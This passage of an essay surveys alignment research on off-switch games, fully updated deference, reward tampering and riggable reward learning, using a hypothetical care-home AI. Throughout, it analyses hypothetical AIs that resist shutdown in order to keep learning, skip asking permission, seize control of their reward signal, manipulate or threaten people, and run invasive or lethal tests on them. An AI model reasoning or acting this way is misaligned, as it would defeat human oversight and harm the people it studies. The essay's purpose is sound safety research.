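Neth repeats an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the hotel's utility to her is equally likely to lie anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking it is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she refuses and gets 0. Asking is worth 18. If Rob is more confident that Alice would approve and puts the utility between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth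 40.5, so Rob still asks but gains only half a unit.

The result depends on the robot being uncertain about U. A robot that is certain of U learns nothing by waiting, and it should disable the switch if it thinks the human might make the wrong choice. The human's choice must also depend on U. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would learn nothing about U from her choice and would have no reason to allow it.

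Making the robot as unsure as possible makes it more deferential but less useful, because a robot with no idea what people want can't pick useful actions to propose. In a version of the game where the robot gets a noisy observation of the human's preference, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence warranted. Making it more deferential reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from.

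### Permission from people who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered people who choose badly. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, since the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor. For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derived

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(C)

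Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, and π′(U) is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better. P(C) is the probability that she overrides the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with her sensitivity to what is good for her. The second term is what the robot would lose if her overrides had nothing to do with U. When the second term is larger, the robot stops deferring to her.

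Later work generalized this. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any belief the robot might have and any pattern of human irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot dealing with a human of limited rationality will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty alone may not be enough.

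Neth shows that even a small chance of a misleading answer can stop an agent from asking. Suppose Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90, and Alice's answer is misleading with probability ε, perhaps because Rob mishears her or she is deceiving herself. Asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, while booking outright is worth 40, so Rob books without asking if ε is more than about 1.2%. For any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident Rob would do the same.

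Rob may still value information in this case. If ε is 2%, deferring is worth about 39.7, but hearing Alice's answer and then choosing freely is worth 40, because Rob would book regardless of her answer. Deferring gives Rob information but also takes away its choice. An agent can therefore satisfy every assumption of Good's theorem and still ignore people's answers after hearing them.

Neth accepts that Rob is right to ignore an answer that is probably a mistake, if Rob's prior is reasonable. But Russell's group proposed deference partly because designers can't be trusted to write down the right utility function, and Neth doubts that they would find the right prior any easier to write down. An agent with a strange prior could dismiss people's valid objections as errors.

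The invasive test from the earlier worked example shows how this could apply to over-investigation. With 10,000 units at stake, the test was worth 950 more than asking people what happiness is. Suppose the agent now thinks there is a 95% chance of that gain and a 5% chance that the test is unacceptable and would result in a loss of 2,000. Going ahead is worth 802.5 on average, and asking permission is worth 902.5 if people always judge correctly. But if they would also refuse more than about 11% of the tests worth running, the agent does better by not asking.

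People would refuse nearly every such request, and the agent could predict this. If it thought they refused because such tests are wrong, it would already know not to run one. If it thought they refused out of squeamishness, regardless of the test's merits, it would learn nothing from a refusal and have no reason to respect it. So a firm rule against experiments on people restrains this agent only if the agent treats the rule as evidence about what people value.

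### The problem of fully updated deference

In the Off-Switch Game, the robot can learn about its goal only from whether the human presses the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) takes this to mean that an agent's deference depends on what other information it can get, as well as on how well calibrated it is.

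The best-known statement of the objection is *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on Arbital, a wiki on AI alignment. In its example, an AI gives equal probability to three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, and believes that people will pursue something fairly good under whichever function is correct. The AI begins to optimize U₁, then sees its programmers approaching the shutdown button. It concludes that U₁ was wrong and that U₂ and U₃ are equally likely.

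In the care home, U₁ could stand for smiling, U₂ for reporting satisfaction and U₃ for a brain state. The system has started to produce smiles, and the engineers are coming to turn it off. The numbers below are invented, but the first five policies come from Arbital.

| Policy | Utility if happiness is reporting satisfaction | If it is a brain state | Expected utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep producing smiles | 10 | 10 | 10 |
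| Switch to satisfied reports | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Switch to the brain state | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Find the best compromise | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Shut down and leave it to people | 70 | 70 | 70 |

Shutting down is the best of the five. People are worse at producing either kind of happiness than the system would be, but they know which kind to produce. In general, the AI prefers shutdown to a compromise when

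½U₂(c) + ½U₃(c) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃)

where *c* is the outcome of the AI's best compromise, and v₂ and v₃ are the outcomes people would reach if U₂ or U₃ were correct. This requires that no compromise does well under both functions. If the two possibilities were paperclips and staples, the AI could fill half the universe with each, which would probably beat anything people would do. With a wide variety of candidate goals a good compromise is harder to find, so shutdown looks better.

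Arbital adds a sixth policy, in which the AI avoids shutdown, gathers as much evidence as possible about which function is correct, and optimizes that one. In the care home example, this policy is worth 100 minus the value lost in learning, so it beats shutdown if that loss is less than 30. An AI that can foresee this has a reason to resist the engineers while it is still unsure.

The system wouldn't have to hurt anyone to learn this way. If it could ask the residents a harmless question whose answer was right 90% of the time, the sixth policy would be worth 90. Even an answer that was right just over 70% of the time would make the system avoid shutdown. An invasive test that was always right would be worth 10 more than the 90% question, so the system would run it if it counted the harm as less than 10. Resisting shutdown and running invasive tests are therefore separate failures, but the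 first makes the second harder to stop.

Shutdown would be more attractive if the system expected people to repair it, or build a better one, and then carry on with its help. If that raised the value of shutdown from 70 to 95, the 90% question would no longer justify resisting. A perfect test would justify resisting only if it did less than 5 units of harm. Otherwise, the system would let the engineers turn it off.

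Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, give a small example of an agent that stays on in order to learn. They extend the Off-Switch Game to 100 rounds and let the robot choose between two actions. The robot proposes the first action, and the human tells it to shut off. It would comply if there were only one round, but it has 99 left, and the second action might turn out to be good. So instead of shutting off, it does nothing for the rest of the round and proposes the second action in the next. Freedman and Gleave fix this by letting the human say "wait" as well as "shut off", so that a robot told to shut off can infer that it has nothing better to propose.

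They conclude, fairly reassuringly, that the robots that disobey in these games mostly pause or ask for more information, and are unlikely to take the action the human has just rejected. But these robots get information only by proposing actions and hearing what the human says. If a robot could also experiment on her, telling it to wait would stop its proposed action, but it could still experiment in the meantime.

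### Trying to make the answer unobservable

A designer might try to prevent the sixth policy by making the AI believe that no observation could settle which function is correct. Arbital explains why this is difficult. The AI defers because it expects people to act differently depending on which function is correct. If they will, the AI can learn the answer by watching them. If they would act much the same either way, and the result is good under both functions, the AI can probably find an even better compromise without them. If the correct function has no connection to what people do, the AI has no reason to defer to them.

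This makes the problem harder than it might seem from the care home example. The more the system trusts people to act on what they know about happiness, the more willing it is to hand over control to them, but also the more it can expect to learn from studying them.

Arbital uses T for the goal that the AI would have after seeing all the evidence it could reasonably get. Any uncertainty left at that point makes no practical difference, because the AI can average over it and treat the result as a fixed utility function. People don't need to be able to stop the AI if T is close to what they value, but if T is far from that, the AI will resist them much as it would if they had given it the wrong goal from the start. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs scenarios in which a programmer's mistake in specifying the possible reward functions removes the AI's incentive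 to obey a shutdown command.

To avoid this, the AI would have to believe that its conclusions will be worse than people's even after it has considered all the evidence, including the fact that people want to stop it. Arbital offers no way to write down such a belief, but suggests looking at the Death in Damascus puzzle, in which a reliable predictor has told you that you will die in whichever of two cities you choose.

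### The exchange between Russell and Yudkowsky

The blogger Scott Alexander published a short debate between Russell and Yudkowsky about this problem in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He illustrates it with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. People try to persuade the AI to let them shut it down, arguing that whatever they fill the universe with afterwards will at least be the right colour. The AI asks them what their favourite colour is, and when they say red, it kills everyone and makes red paperclips.

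Russell answered that an AI designed as he proposes would let people shut it down. It would start from a weak prior over many utility functions and gradually become more confident. Meanwhile, it would act cautiously, ask permission and observe more. He added that "do nothing, keep observing" is itself an action, so the Off-Switch Game's reasoning applies to it. If continued observation is guaranteed to be harmless, he doesn't see the problem. If it might do harm, for example because the AI is using scarce resources or blocking train tracks, the AI can't be sure people will allow it and should ask them.

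Yudkowsky replied that the AI will stop exploring when further evidence is no longer worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. The AI can foresee that point, so it will protect itself now in order to reach it. He thinks the AI will always do better to "extract all the tangled info from the humans" and act on it than to let them shut it down.

Neither of them discusses invasive tests, but Russell's argument clearly implies that the system should ask before paralysing a resident's face, since doing so might be harmful. This works if the system is unsure whether people will allow the test and treats their answer as good evidence about whether to go ahead. The system also has to recognize that the test might be harmful, which it might not do if it were certain that the resident did not count as human.

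On Yudkowsky's account, the only limit on how the AI investigates is the drawbacks it counts, and those may not include people's pain. Extracting the information could therefore hurt people, though his argument doesn't imply that it will. In Alexander's story, the AI gets what it needs by asking a polite question, and the killing comes afterwards.

According to Alexander, the main question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct. Russell said that the paperclip AI could exist only if its designers gave it a prior that assigned zero probability to everything except people wanting paperclips in one of three colours. In Bayesian updating, the agent multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by how well the hypothesis predicts the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the agent sees. With a broader prior, people's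 screams would be strong evidence against the hypothesis that they want paperclips. Russell added that if the prior left out the true utility function but included one that was 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible value, which is probably far more than they could achieve on their own.

Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can write such a prior. He expects that any rule people currently know how to state would settle on something far from human values once the AI had gathered all the evidence it considered worth having. He agrees that a machine that learns values is progress towards an AI that people would never need to stop, and that the right learning rule is probably much simpler than a full description of human values. But he thinks even a perfect rule would not produce an AI that lets people stop it, so a single mistake in the rule could be impossible to correct.

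The same disagreement arises over the care system's three hypotheses. Suppose a resident's happiness consists in her life going well by her own standards, which is not one of the three. Her reports may still match it better than her smiles do, so a test could make the system more confident in the hypothesis about reports, which is wrong. The tests would hurt people, and no number of them could raise the probability of the correct hypothesis above zero.

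Even if the right account of happiness is on the list, the system may run invasive tests. To avoid this, it also needs to give some weight to the possibility that people care about what happens to them while it is learning. A prior that covers only the final state of the world, such as how many residents end up happy, leaves out that concern. If the prior includes it, people's objections to a test are evidence about the system's goal, and Russell's argument for asking first is much stronger. This requirement is weaker than getting all of human values right, and designers might be able to meet it even if Yudkowsky is correct about the rest.

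### When neither side has all the information

The Off-Switch Game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. An agent planning an experiment would usually know much more about it than the people it asked. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, studied what happens when each side sees only part of the situation. In one of their examples, an AI assistant has some code that would delete files from a user's computer. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy code written for version 1.0 or modern code written for version 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

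| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits for the user, her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code then yields +3 or −1, while modern code yields +5 on version 2.0 and 0 on version 1.0, where the user refuses it. The average rises to 1.75. So even though the user is perfectly rational and wants exactly what the assistant wants, the assistant does best by bypassing her half the time.

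Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the AI knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Similarly, there is a best policy on which the AI always defers if it can tell the human everything it has observed, and one on which it never defers if the human can tell it everything she has observed.

The last of these results is close to Yudkowsky's point. Once an agent has learned everything relevant from people, it no longer needs their permission. For invasive tests, this suggests that designers should put at least as much effort into getting the agent to explain its plans as into getting people to explain their values. If the agent fully described an experiment, including what it expected to learn and how the subject would suffer, it could let people decide without losing anything by its own standards.

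Partial explanations are less reliable. Garber and colleagues give cases in which letting the AI send one more message changes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. In another case, the AI defers less often because the human knows more about her own computer. With more information, the two can act in a better set of situations, which sometimes requires the AI to act alone. Telling the human more can also lead to worse results when she doesn't take into account what the AI's request reveals. An AI that expected this could have a reason to keep her less informed.

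Waiting less is not necessarily bad in these games, since the best policy is defined as the one that gives both sides the highest expected payoff. But Garber and colleagues warn that the payoff may not capture everything the human wants. For an invasive test, the payoff might include the value of knowing what happiness is but leave out the subject's right to refuse.

All these results make deference depend on what the agent expects to gain from it. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi proposes giving deference its own utility function and ranking it strictly above the agent's task, along with truthfulness and keeping the off switch accessible. He claims this is the first complete formal solution for the off-switch game, including versions with many steps and partial information. If the ranking held in a real system, the agent would not weigh people's refusal to allow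 an experiment against the value of the answer, however many residents might benefit. It would still have to recognize a refusal, which may be difficult with a resident who can't speak.

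## Experiments that alter or destroy what they examine

An agent that only watched people would harm nobody, but watching can't separate two candidate referents that always occur together. Written in terms of odds, the rule of Bayesian updating is:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | hypothesis A) ÷ P(evidence | hypothesis B)

The care system began with odds of 5 to 2 in favour of reported satisfaction over smiling. Suppose it then observes a thousand residents whom the nurses mark as happy, and all of them smile and say they are satisfied. Both hypotheses predicted this equally well, so the odds stay at 5 to 2.

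To learn more, the system has to find or create a case where the markers differ. If one resident in 200 smiles while dissatisfied, a home with 40 residents has only about an 18% chance of housing one. Natural exceptions are also unusual in other ways. The woman with Parkinson's disease has a stiff face, but she may also have trouble walking, which could affect how the nurses rate her. An experimenter who paralysed the faces of randomly chosen residents would get plenty of cases and could rule out such explanations. Nobody would object if the experimenter altered pictures of faces instead, as in Armstrong's example.

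*Empirically Verifying Hypotheses Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes agents that experiment in this way. The agents test a hypothesis by acting on their environment, sometimes through many steps, without first drawing an explicit causal diagram. They needed a pretraining stage because they did not learn to do this from reward alone.

In an experiment about a goal, the agent needs to create the unusual case and also get some sign of which marker counted, such as a nurse's verdict or a reward.

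### The box, the camera and the piece of paper

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives numerical rewards and learns which actions lead to more of them. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022) that a sufficiently capable agent of this kind would experiment to find out what its reward depends on. Cohen explained the argument on the podcast Hear This Idea, in the episode *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, and he and Hutter summarized it in an article for The Decoder.

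In one thought experiment, a magic box displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The box is always right, so the designers have avoided the problem of measuring what is good. But the agent's past rewards fit two models equally well: a *distal* model, in which reward equals the number on the box, and a *proximal* model, in which it equals the number in the camera's image.

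The agent can test the models by putting a paper with a different number between the box and the camera. It then receives the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. From then on, it tries to control what the camera sees. Cohen and Hutter expect it to try to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and meddling humans, and to compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

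The argument rests on six assumptions, most of which Cohen thinks could fail for some agents.

| Assumption about the agent | Where it could fail |
| --- | --- |
| It forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do | Narrow tasks that a fixed policy can do well |
| It plans rationally under uncertainty and values information | An agent designed to violate the assumption, as one of Cohen's is |
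| It does not consider the distal model far more plausible from the start | A chess program, for which "I get reward for winning" is much the simpler model |
| It can test the models cheaply | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
| Its possible actions include some that would give it control over its reward | An agent in a sealed room that can only display text |
| It can beat people who try to stop it | An agent not much more capable than people |

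Only the first four are needed to give the agent a reason to experiment. The other two concern what it does with the result, so someone who doubts that an AI could take over the world could still accept that it would run the test.

The further ahead an agent plans, the less plausible the proximal model needs to be for a test to be worthwhile. In an invented example, improving the world yields a reward of 0.7 a day under either model. Covering the camera with a card marked "1" yields 1 a day if the reward depends on what the camera sees, but only 0.3 if it depends on the number on the box, because the agent is neglecting the world. The test takes a day and yields no reward. If the agent considers the two models equally likely, testing increases its expected total reward over any period of six days or more. If it gives the proximal model a probability of one in a thousand, the period must be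 a little over six years, and at one in a billion it must be more than six million years. An agent that plans for the distant future therefore has reason to test many strange ideas about its reward that an agent with a short horizon can safely ignore.

The test with the paper hurts nobody. But Cohen also describes a version in which a person sits at a computer and types in how satisfied she is with the world. To test whether its reward tracks her satisfaction or her typing, the agent would need her to type a high score while she was miserable, which it could arrange by threatening her. Cohen doesn't describe that test, but it has the same structure as the one with the paper.

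The result of such a test is also predictable. The reward reaches the agent through the camera, so it will match the camera whenever the camera and the box disagree. If the care system got its reward from a tablet on which residents rate their day, the system could change a rating, receive the higher reward and conclude that the tablet was what mattered, so that an honest inquiry turned into wireheading. An agent that treated its reward as fallible evidence about something else, as Yudkowsky proposed, could instead conclude that the paper had blocked the camera's view and that the result was not evidence of what its designers cared about. Cohen's agent can't interpret the result this way, because its goal is to maximize the reward it receives.

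Cohen thinks a similar problem affects agents that infer a goal from human behaviour instead of receiving a reward. Such an agent might conclude that people act for their own good, or that they act in order to have human-like actions entered into its machine. He concedes that this agent may be more likely than one that receives a reward to dismiss the second, proximal model as implausible from the start.

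### Would a trained agent run the test?

One of the podcast's hosts suggested showing the agent the paper trick during training and telling it that those rewards did not count. Cohen replied that the designers would have to signal this somehow, perhaps by pressing a button. The agent could then adopt the model "reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button", which also fits the new data. This model is more complicated than the original, and Cohen thought that adding more such complications might eventually make an agent ignore proximal models. He said he would like someone to find out whether this is reasonable.

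Alex Turner makes a more basic objection in *Reward is not the optimization target*, an Alignment Forum post. He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. An agent trained with rewards for eating pizza would have to prefer reward without pizza to pizza without reward. Turner argues that training doesn't generally produce such agents, because reward shapes an agent's habits without becoming something the agent wants. The podcast's other host compared this to breeding from the best-behaved dog in each litter, where no dog ever learns about the selection. In 2023 Turner added a note that his post concerns model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly rather than having the agent plan with a model of the world.

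Cohen replies that some agents have to work out their goal as they go. For example, an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games must treat something it observes as evidence of what counts as success in each game, and it could interfere with that observation. He also doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any person without trying to. Someone who answered the LessWrong question *when is reward ever the optimization target* similarly argues that some systems, including smart reinforcement learners, will pursue reward and others won't. The respondent admits that the answer rests on theory, not experiments, so the disagreement about highly capable agents remains open.

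Human evolution seems to be a counterexample to Cohen's view, since natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but few people treat this as a goal in itself. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and can test a policy only when someone lives it out. Evolution has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks, but a training algorithm with a model of the world could test policies in imagined situations that include them.

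Cohen also discusses a game in which a star always appears on the right during training, a case much like the agents that ran past the coin. He thinks a more capable agent would try one interpretation, see whether it got reward, and update. But he notes that an agent may stop receiving rewards after training, and then it can't learn the answer this way. His test therefore applies most directly to agents that keep getting information about their goal while they work. A chatbot assistant might treat a user's "perfect, that's great" as such information.

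Cohen and his co-authors do not extend the argument to all AI. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) had already linked the incentive to seize power over one's own reward to reinforcement learning in particular. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter) argues that advanced systems that merely imitate people would be unlikely to cause human extinction. That conclusion covers only extinction, and a good imitator might still experiment on people, since people experiment on one another.

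### Three kinds of invasive test

The tests an agent might run on people differ in what they can reveal and in what they leave behind.

*Destructive measurement* ruins what it examines. The care system might dissect a resident's brain to see fine structure that no scan can show. It could do this only once to each person, and couldn't question her afterwards. It would therefore do best to record her reports until they stopped being useful and then dissect her, or to choose someone who already couldn't answer questions. A good enough scanner would remove the reason for dissection, because it would provide the same data and the resident could still answer questions.

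*Forced variation* puts people into different states to find out which states the concept refers to. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into rats' brains. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) cites this as a way of increasing reward directly, and compares it to using pleasure-inducing drugs. The care system could give residents a euphoric drug to learn whether their reports follow their brain chemistry. The subjects usually survive, so the system can repeat the test. Changing the menu is also forced variation, but a mild change may not separate two conditions that nearly always occur together in ordinary life. To separate them, an agent might have to create extreme conditions.

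*Manipulation of the source* changes what people say or want. It can be a real experiment, as when a nurse asks the same question in two wordings to learn how much the answers depend on the wording. It can also be helpful. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (2024) describes an AI agent that encourages a person towards a goal by changing how she makes decisions. It might have her vividly imagine future events, so that she gives more weight to the future, or offer her a badge. The agent doesn't know in advance how she will respond, and it is penalized for each intervention and again if she gives up.

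Manipulation becomes more dangerous when the agent's own goal depends on what people say, because the agent can then change its goal by changing their answers. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* points out that an agent may also have an incentive to manipulate the feedback from which other agents learn their goals, so that they behave in ways that suit it.

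### When the agent can choose its own answer

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn their goal while pursuing it. In its main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and that parent's answer settles the matter. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the child gets a reward of 10 if the answer is "banker" and 1 if it is "doctor". Whether asking counts as learning depends on what the child believes about the parents.

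| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

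A learning process is *unriggable* if nothing the agent does can change, on average, which reward function it expects to learn. This resembles the "conservation of expected correctness" that Armstrong required in *Cake, or death!* The child who knows that the parents disagree has a riggable learning process, because the child can determine the career by choosing which parent to ask.

A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the agent merely discovers those facts. In symbols, some fixed rule P(R | μ) must give the probability of each reward function R in each possible environment μ, and after any history *h* of actions and observations the agent's beliefs must satisfy

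P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career they favour, and either of them can reveal it. If their answers are independent, there may be a world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". In that world, asking her makes banking right and asking him makes medicine right, so the rule would have to give banking a probability of both 1 and 0. No such rule exists, even though the child can't predict which parent will give the easier answer.

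Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that any unriggable process has the same expected results as some uninfluenceable one if the set of possible environments is large enough. But a process that is only unriggable can still go badly wrong. In their chess example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the goal so that it gets a reward if its opponent wins. The chance that it will want white to win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. The agent reverses the goal anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

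An agent with a riggable learning process may choose an action that is a loss under every candidate goal. Suppose the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", and asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because the reward of 10 for becoming a banker, minus the penalty, is more than the reward of 1 for becoming a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent never makes such a sacrifice if its learning process is unriggable. They also prove that for every riggable process, the reward functions can be reassigned so that an optimal agent would make one.

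They ran the example on a small grid, with money one square north of the agent, a stethoscope one square south, the father one square west and the mother two squares east. Each turn carried a penalty of 0.1. They compared a standard agent, which learns from the first parent it asks, with a "counterfactual" agent, whose goal is whatever the mother would say if it went straight to her. They also used the mother's answer to judge each agent's true performance.

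| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

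When the mother was certain to say "banker", the standard agent could already predict her answer but still visited her, because the answer didn't count until she gave it. Asking her took only a few turns. But suppose a care system's rule were that happiness is whatever residents say it is after treatment. The system would have to treat and question them even if it could predict every word, and it would favour treatments that made them name something easy to provide. Flawed learning can therefore lead to harmful tests that provide no useful information.

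Designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by using a counterfactual agent. Suppose they tell an agent to pursue the goal that someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can then write the goal itself. It gains nothing by doing so if they instead tell it to pursue the goal that someone *would have* written had the agent never been switched on, because its own note is no evidence of what would otherwise have been in the envelope.

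### Why an honest learner might still dissect

Uninfluenceable learning removes the agent's reason to steer the answer, but not its reason to dissect people, because dissection can reveal facts. This is an inference from the definition given by Armstrong and colleagues, who do not discuss the point.

In the grid case where the parents agree, the agent expects a reward of 4.9 if it takes the money without asking anyone, and 5.2 if it asks the father first. Suppose neither parent will speak, but the agent can learn their shared opinion by cutting open the father's head, which takes as long as asking him. The agent again expects 5.2, so it goes ahead. The two reward functions cover only money, stethoscopes and turns, so the father's death does not reduce the agent's reward. Even if the agent did count the harm, it would still operate as long as the penalty was less than 0.3. The learning process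 stays uninfluenceable because the operation does not change what the parents thought.

Designers who want an uninfluenceable process cannot prevent this by ruling that only spoken answers count. In such a process, the agent's beliefs about its goal must follow from its beliefs about the environment, however it formed them. If a dissection revealed what the parents thought, an agent that ignored the finding would no longer fit the definition. The designers would need a separate restriction on how the agent may gather evidence.

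Making learning uninfluenceable may even remove an accidental limit on investigation. The standard agent on the grid refused to ask when it knew that both parents would say "doctor". An uninfluenceable learner has no such reason to avoid an unwelcome answer, and it generally expects to do at least as well after free evidence as before. The counterfactual method could also make ordinary questions less useful. A resident who has lived with the care system for a year may no longer say what she would have said without it. If traces of her earlier opinions survived in her memory, the system might prefer examining her brain to asking her.

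The method gives some protection to the people the agent learns from. An uninfluenceable learner gains nothing from frightening a resident into saying she is satisfied, because it knows that her statement reflects the threat. It also has some reason to keep her alive and honest, but only while it may have more questions for her. The method doesn't rule out drugging her to see how her reports change.

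Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge two practical difficulties. If people can modify a learning process while the agent is running, the process will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle a great deal in advance. They would also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent", which brings back the problem of specifying what words refer to. If human values have no "true essence", as Armstrong believes, there may also be no fact about the environment that determines what "happiness" means. The designers would then have to choose the rule P(R | μ) themselves, and the agent could only learn from its experiments what follows from that choice.

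### Learning people's weaknesses along with their values

Even harmless research into what people value can produce dangerous knowledge. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) distinguish a person's preferences from her irrationalities, the ways her decisions depart from those of a perfectly rational agent. Preferences and irrationalities together determine her behaviour, but Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that they can't be inferred from her behaviour alone.

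A resident who refuses to go for a walk may dislike walking, or she may enjoy it but greatly overestimate her risk of falling. The care system can't tell which by counting refusals. It could use forced variation, taking her out against her will to see whether she enjoyed herself. If she did, the system would have learned something about her preferences, but also that a fear of falling can keep her indoors.

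Gorman and Armstrong illustrate the danger with a simulated video recommender. Each day it picks one of 1,000 videos for a user, and it succeeds if the user watches to the end. Every video has five features that appeal to preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that exploit irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Every user has a matching set of ten numbers. If D is the distance between video and user on the preference features, and d is the distance on the irrationality features, then

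chance of watching to the end = e^(−D² − d²)

value to the user = 10 − 100D²

The value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing is set to zero, so watching a video is worthwhile only if its D² is below 0.1. Suppose one video has a D² of 0.15 and a d² of 0.1, which gives the user a 78% chance of finishing it and a loss of 5 from watching it. Another has a D² of 0.05 and a d² of 0.7, which gives her a 47% chance of finishing it and a gain of 5. A recommender that maximizes only her chance of finishing will pick the first video, even though watching it leaves her worse off.

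Averaged over 150 simulated users, a recommender that knew both preferences and irrationalities got users to finish videos about 77% of the time, and their reward was about −2.4. A recommender that always chose the video the user would like best got them to finish only about 46% of the time, but their reward was about +3. Recommenders that knew only preferences or only irrationalities were equally good at first at getting users to finish. The one that knew preferences did less harm until it learned the users' irrationalities from what they watched. The one that knew irrationalities exploited them fully at first and became less harmful as it learned what users liked.

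The simulation shows how the harm could arise but not how large it would be in practice. Gorman and Armstrong stipulated that exploiting an irrationality gives the user nothing, and they chose the scale for measuring her losses. But they cite a field experiment on a real recommender in which some clicks came from users who had trouble finding what they wanted. A system that maximized clicks would have made that problem worse.

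Another version of the simulation deals more directly with uncertainty about what data refers to. Gorman and Armstrong call an algorithm's knowledge *grounded* if the algorithm can connect its data to things in the world. The ordinary recommender learned from a rejected video only that the user had not finished it. A person might also notice where the user stopped and work out what had put her off. To imitate this, they gave a recommender one of the user's ten numbers, chosen at random, each time she rejected a video. It began no better than the uninformed recommender but soon did almost as well as the fully informed one. They warn that a system with a large store of data could suddenly become much more powerful if it worked out what the data meant.

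Gorman and Armstrong recommend that AI systems learn values directly instead of first learning people's biases and then deducing values from behaviour. But a system needs some assumptions about irrationality to interpret behaviour at all. They suggest that people supply these, for example by telling the system that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is bad, though they say a complete list would be too long to write by hand. An agent that filled the gaps by manipulating people and recording how their answers changed would learn how to manipulate them, which is the knowledge Gorman and Armstrong consider most dangerous for it to have.

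## Curiosity as a goal, and exploration with irreversible results

Suppose an agent wants to know what "happiness" refers to only so that it can make people happy. Once further tests can't change what it does, it has no reason to run them. An agent with a curiosity drive has reason to continue as long as it expects to learn something. That could make it more dangerous to the people it studies, although Elon Musk has argued that an extremely curious AI would be the safest kind.

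Researchers often measure learning by *information gain*, the divergence between an agent's posterior and its prior. If P(h) is the probability the agent gives hypothesis *h* before it sees the evidence *e*, and P(h | e) is the probability afterwards, then

information gain = Σₕ P(h | e) × log₂ [P(h | e) ÷ P(h)]

The gain is measured in bits. An agent gains one bit when it learns the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers it had considered equally likely. It gains nothing if the evidence doesn't change its probabilities. To compare tests, the agent averages the gain from each test's possible results, weighting each result by its probability.

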